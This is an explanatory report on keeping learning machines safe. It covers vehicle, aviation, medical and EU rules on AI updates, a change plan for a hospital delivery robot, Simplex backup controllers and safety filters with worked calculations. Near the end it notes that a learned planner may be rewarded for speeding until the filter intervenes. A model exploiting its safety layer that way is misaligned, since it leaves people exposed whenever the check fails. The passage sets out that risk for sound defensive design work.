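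The UN's vehicle forum then adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) as guidance. The document recommends that AI updates not significantly change a certified function unless the manufacturer has the function certified again. The manufacturer still has to judge which changes are significant, which is hard when a change to prediction software can lead cars to pass stopped school buses, as happened with Waymo's cars. A more recent document, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, leaves less room for judgement. It describes regulated vehicle systems as not learning in the field. Any retraining makes a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update.

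The UN rules of June 2026 leave several difficult AI questions for later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a second phase of work will cover "software parameter adaptation" and end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. The final draft amendments are due by January 2029. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A separate UN group on AI is preparing a reference document for June 2027. According to one of its drafts, current rules may need evaluation to deal with AI-specific testing and updating.

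It is especially hard to tell what an update has changed in an end-to-end system. When separate components detect pedestrians and plan the route, engineers can retrain one and look for effects on the other, but retraining a single model that does both may affect everything it does. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) reports that end-to-end driver assistance may not meet all the existing UN requirements, partly because engineers sometimes can't practically set bounds on it. EU law has an exemption process for such new technologies.

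Aviation guidance doesn't provide for learning in service either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leaves online learning out of its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE drafted the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324, their joint process for aircraft AI, for models that engineers train offline and then hold fixed. Neither document offers a route to approval for an aircraft system that keeps learning in flight, and the FAA still treats such learning as a research topic.

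A freeze has to cover everything that shapes behaviour. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers of fully automated vehicles use an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. But data can change behaviour too: the ITU's expert warned in 2023 that map updates could harm automated driving, and a map error later helped keep a Cruise robotaxi moving with a pedestrian underneath it. The hospital's supplier should therefore freeze the robot's maps, settings and any memory of past deliveries along with its model. Each morning the robot could compute a digital fingerprint of all these files and stay in its bay if it differed from the approved one.

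Freezing a system slows its improvement. If a learned change would prevent four patient injuries a year and approval takes three months, about one preventable injury will occur during the wait. Much of the benefit is only delayed, because the supplier can train the next release on this year's recordings. Local adaptation is harder to replace. von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn, in *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI*, point to medical models that allow more personalised treatment by continuing to adapt to new data. A single release for every hospital can't personalise treatment for each patient in this way.

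In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a way to reduce the delay. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, regulators would oversee a manufacturer's "AI management system", which covers data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, and would not need to re-approve model updates. An authority with few AI specialists could probably check an organisation's procedures better than it could inspect a model. But good procedures can still miss a fault, as Waymo's missed the school-bus fault.

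### Approving changes in advance

American law offers medical device makers an alternative to seeking approval for every significant change. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make.

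Suppose a company sells a monitor that warns intensive-care nurses when an adult patient is about to deteriorate. The monitor catches 90% of cases but gives too many false alarms, so the company wants to retrain it every month. A plan has three parts, shown here with invented details for the monitor.

| Part of the plan | What it explains | For the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, specifically enough to test | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with the same sensors and the same kind of patient |
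| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, evaluate and release | Test each version on 1,000 new cases; release it only if it catches at least 900 and gives fewer false alarms |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer false alarms could mean later warnings, so the test also measures warning time |

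If the company later wants to use the monitor on children, the plan won't cover it, and the company has to go back to the FDA.

Repeating the release test weakens it. A version that really catches only 88% of cases has about a 2.7% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests a version that bad every month, there is a 28% chance that at least one will pass within a year. Raising the pass mark to 910 cases would cut the yearly chance to about 2%, but a version exactly as good as the current one would then fail about five times in six. Whoever approves a plan should ask how hard the test is and how often the company will use it.

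### European law on machines that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes some safety components of products. After a substantial modification, a provider normally has to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

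The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. The hospital's robot could create one by labelling its own training pictures. If the detector misses a nurse in a dark coat, the robot labels the picture as an empty corridor. The next round of training teaches the detector to classify dark coats as empty corridor, and it misses more people wearing them. Having a person label a sample of the pictures would help, particularly those where the camera and the laser scanner disagreed.

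These duties don't yet apply to AI in machines. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as their start date for AI in such products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. EU lawmakers have also debated regulating machinery mainly through its own law.

That law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to include in their risk assessments the hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour". A supplier that wants its robot to learn quicker ways past people would therefore have to consider close passes before the sale, even if the robot makes none on its first day. The control system must also keep the machine to its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor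 its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

The word "intended" leaves a gap in the risk assessment. If nobody meant the robot to learn to push doors open, the supplier could argue that it had no duty to assess that change. The restriction to a defined task should still rule out the change, provided the supplier defines the task more precisely than "deliver goods".

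Road vehicles fall mostly outside both laws because the EU approves them separately. The EU's rules on automated valet parking are a useful model of a narrow limit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to specify a safety distance and the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating domain. A similar process in the hospital would have required someone to consider the robots before turning the storeroom into a children's clinic.

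### A change plan for the hospital robot

The core of the supplier's plan could fit on a page.

| Planned change | Approved range | Test before it takes effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's estimate of its own braking | 0.7 to 1.3 m/s² | None to lower it; three stops with a full load to raise it | One good stop on a dry floor makes the estimate too high |
| Routes and timing | Mapped corridors, except the route to the resuscitation room | Simulate the past month's deliveries | More robots pass the children's clinic |
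| How it passes people | At least 0.8 m of clearance and at most 1.0 m/s | 3,000 simulated passes without a breach, then two weeks on one robot with a porter behind it | People step back into someone else's path |

Everything else stays fixed, including the person detector, the emergency stop and the plan, unless the supplier issues a tested release. A named manager at the hospital approves each new version of the routes and the passing behaviour. The robots keep the previous version so that staff can restore it quickly. If a robot knocks anybody over, staff restore the previous version on every robot.

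The robot can lower its braking estimate without a test because a lower estimate makes it more cautious. It will waste time if it underestimates its brakes, but this is less serious than overestimating them and possibly hitting someone.

Changes that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A new route might take the robot down a narrow corridor where nobody has tested its new way of passing. The supplier should therefore test the latest passing behaviour on the latest routes, even if each has passed its own test.

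The plan's main weakness is that it lists only the changes people expect. Retraining the robot to pass people more smoothly could also alter how it responds to a bed team, and no row in the table covers beds. The supplier can reduce this risk by repeating all the old tests after each change, though those tests may miss the altered response. Even for passing, 3,000 trials without a breach can't rule out a breach rate of nearly one pass in 1,000, or about one breach every five days. The supplier also needs something that prevents a breach when the planner makes a mistake.

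### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers have long paired a complicated controller that they can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, the complicated controller runs the machine most of the time. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still make the machine safe, and switches control to it just before that would become impossible.

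The hospital robot's simple controller only has to stop the robot. Suppose the monitor checks the gap with the laser scanner ten times a second, and the robot is travelling at 1.0 metre a second towards someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second. The robot needs 3.08 metres to stop in time, by the calculation used for the corridor requirement without the camera's detection allowance. The gap closes by 0.26 metres between checks. At 3.5 metres the planner can keep control, because the gap will still be 3.24 metres at the next check. At 3.24 metres the simple controller takes over and brakes, because waiting for another check would shrink the gap to 2.98 metres, less than the robot needs to stop.

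The stop is separate from the planner, so retraining can't weaken or remove it. The supplier has to verify only the monitor, the stopping controller and the switch between them, which together might be a few hundred lines of code.

US Air Force F-16s carry a backup of this kind. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot isn't reacting, software rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control. It has saved more than ten pilots. Volvo's emergency braking could have been a similar backup in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

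A backup controller can take over only if it has a safe action available, and stopping isn't safe for a robot in front of a bed team. Sudden switches between the planner and the backup can also cause trouble. If the planner keeps speeding up and the backup keeps braking, the robot will lurch along the corridor, and people behind it may walk into it.

### A filter on every command

A safety filter avoids the lurching by adjusting commands earlier and more gently. Its designers first choose a barrier function, *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the machine and its surroundings. The function is zero or more in states that count as safe and negative in the rest. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

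rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. When *h* is large, the machine may approach the boundary quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at the boundary it is zero. A machine that starts in a safe state and obeys the rule stays in one, as long as the model behind the rule is correct.

For the robot, a natural choice is the gap to the person minus the separation the robot needs at its current speed:

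*h* = *d* − (0.68 + 1.9*v* + 0.5*v*²)

Here *d* is the gap in metres and *v* is the robot's speed in metres per second. The expression in brackets extends the corridor calculation to any speed, and at full speed it gives the same 3.08 metres.

The gap shrinks at *v* + 1.6, and the required separation changes as the robot speeds up or slows down. If *a* is the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking, the rule becomes

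*a* ≤ (α*h* − *v* − 1.6) ÷ (1.9 + *v*)

The table shows the highest acceleration the filter would allow a robot travelling at 1.0 metre a second, apart from its separate speed limit.

| Gap | *h* | Limit if α is 1 per second | Limit if α is 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00 m | 2.92 m | +0.11 m/s² | +1.12 m/s² |
| 5.00 m | 1.92 m | −0.23 m/s² | +0.43 m/s² |
| 4.00 m | 0.92 m | −0.58 m/s² | −0.26 m/s² |
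| 3.08 m | 0 | −0.90 m/s² | −0.90 m/s² |

Suppose the learned planner commands zero acceleration to hold the robot's speed. With α at 1, the filter allows this at 6 metres, but at 5 metres it substitutes gentle braking, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. With α at 2, the robot holds its speed for longer and has to brake more sharply later, which saves time but may alarm the person walking towards it.

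The filter never requires more than the 1.0 m/s² of deceleration that the brakes can provide, and the supplier has to check this for any barrier function it uses. If the supplier had defined *h* as the gap minus one metre, the robot would have to reverse at 1.6 metres a second whenever somebody walked up to that limit. Even with the better function, *h* will become negative if a person walks up to a stopped robot, and the filter can then only keep the robot still.

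A second barrier function could protect the 0.8-metre clearance for passing. With α at 1 and a clearance of 1.0 metre, *h* is 0.2, so the robot could move sideways towards the person at no more than 0.2 metres a second. Even if the planner had learned to pass people at 0.3 metres, the robot would not get that close unless the person moved towards it. If a visitor steps towards the robot at 0.5 metres a second and there is a patient on the other side, the robot may have no action that satisfies the rule for both people. The designers have to decide in advance what the robot does in that case, and stopping is probably the best choice.

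Filters work on real machines at much higher speeds. In 2022, Andrew Singletary and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested one on a racing drone. A pilot flew it remotely at more than 100 km/h, while a filter running on a 10-gram microcontroller kept it inside a virtual fence. To judge a command, the filter worked out whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the drone inside. When the drone was away from the fence, the filter left the pilot's commands unchanged.

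The pilot is a good stand-in for a learned planner, since the filter worked without information about how the pilot chose each command. The surroundings were easier than a hospital's, because a virtual fence doesn't move and the filter had the fence's exact position. In a hospital corridor, the boundary is a person who may turn round, and the robot has to locate that person with its sensors.

### When the filter is wrong

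The mathematics guarantees that *h* stays above zero only if the robot calculates *h* correctly. Suppose wear has reduced the robot's braking from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s², but the filter still uses the old figure. A robot at full speed that starts responding 3.08 metres from a person will still be moving at about 0.28 m/s when it reaches them, even though the filter worked as designed. If the scanner's beam passes over a patient lying on the floor, the filter uses the distance to the far wall and calculates that the robot has plenty of room.

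Designers can allow for errors of known size. If the measured gap may be wrong by 10 centimetres, they can subtract 10 centimetres from it. The filter can also use the robot's latest braking estimate, as long as the change plan's tests prevent the estimate from rising too easily. But no reasonable margin makes up for a person the sensors have missed, so the robot needs a second kind of sensor that covers the floor.

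Fisher and colleagues propose giving an autonomous system a "self model", which describes how its own parts should behave, and a "safety model" based on its certification. The robot could compare both models with what is happening to detect when its filter is no longer reliable, for example because the camera has slipped. The safety model should also cover the consequences of doing nothing, which matters for a robot whose usual safe response is to stop. This checking is harder than running a filter because the robot needs considerable awareness of its surroundings.

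No sensor directly measures urgency or fear, so the filter can't directly enforce the requirements that the robot give way to a bed team and avoid startling confused patients. The supplier can use measurable substitutes, such as more clearance around anyone moving unsteadily, and rely on testing and written rules for the rest. The filter makes certain collisions much less likely under assumptions that the supplier can list, but the supplier shouldn't tell the hospital that the filter makes the robot safe.

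A learned planner may also come to depend on the filter. If the filter always brakes in time, training gives the planner no incentive to slow down for people itself, and may reward it for going at full speed until the filter intervenes. The robot would then be more dangerous than before whenever the filter failed. The supplier can discourage this by reducing the planner's reward each time the filter changes a command.

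The hospital should count those changes too. Suppose the filter normally overrides the planner about 28 times a week. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about five, so a week with 56 overrides almost certainly means that something has changed. The cause could be the planner or the corridor, and a technician may need several days to find out which. In the meantime, staff can return the robots to the last approved version and see whether the number of overrides falls.
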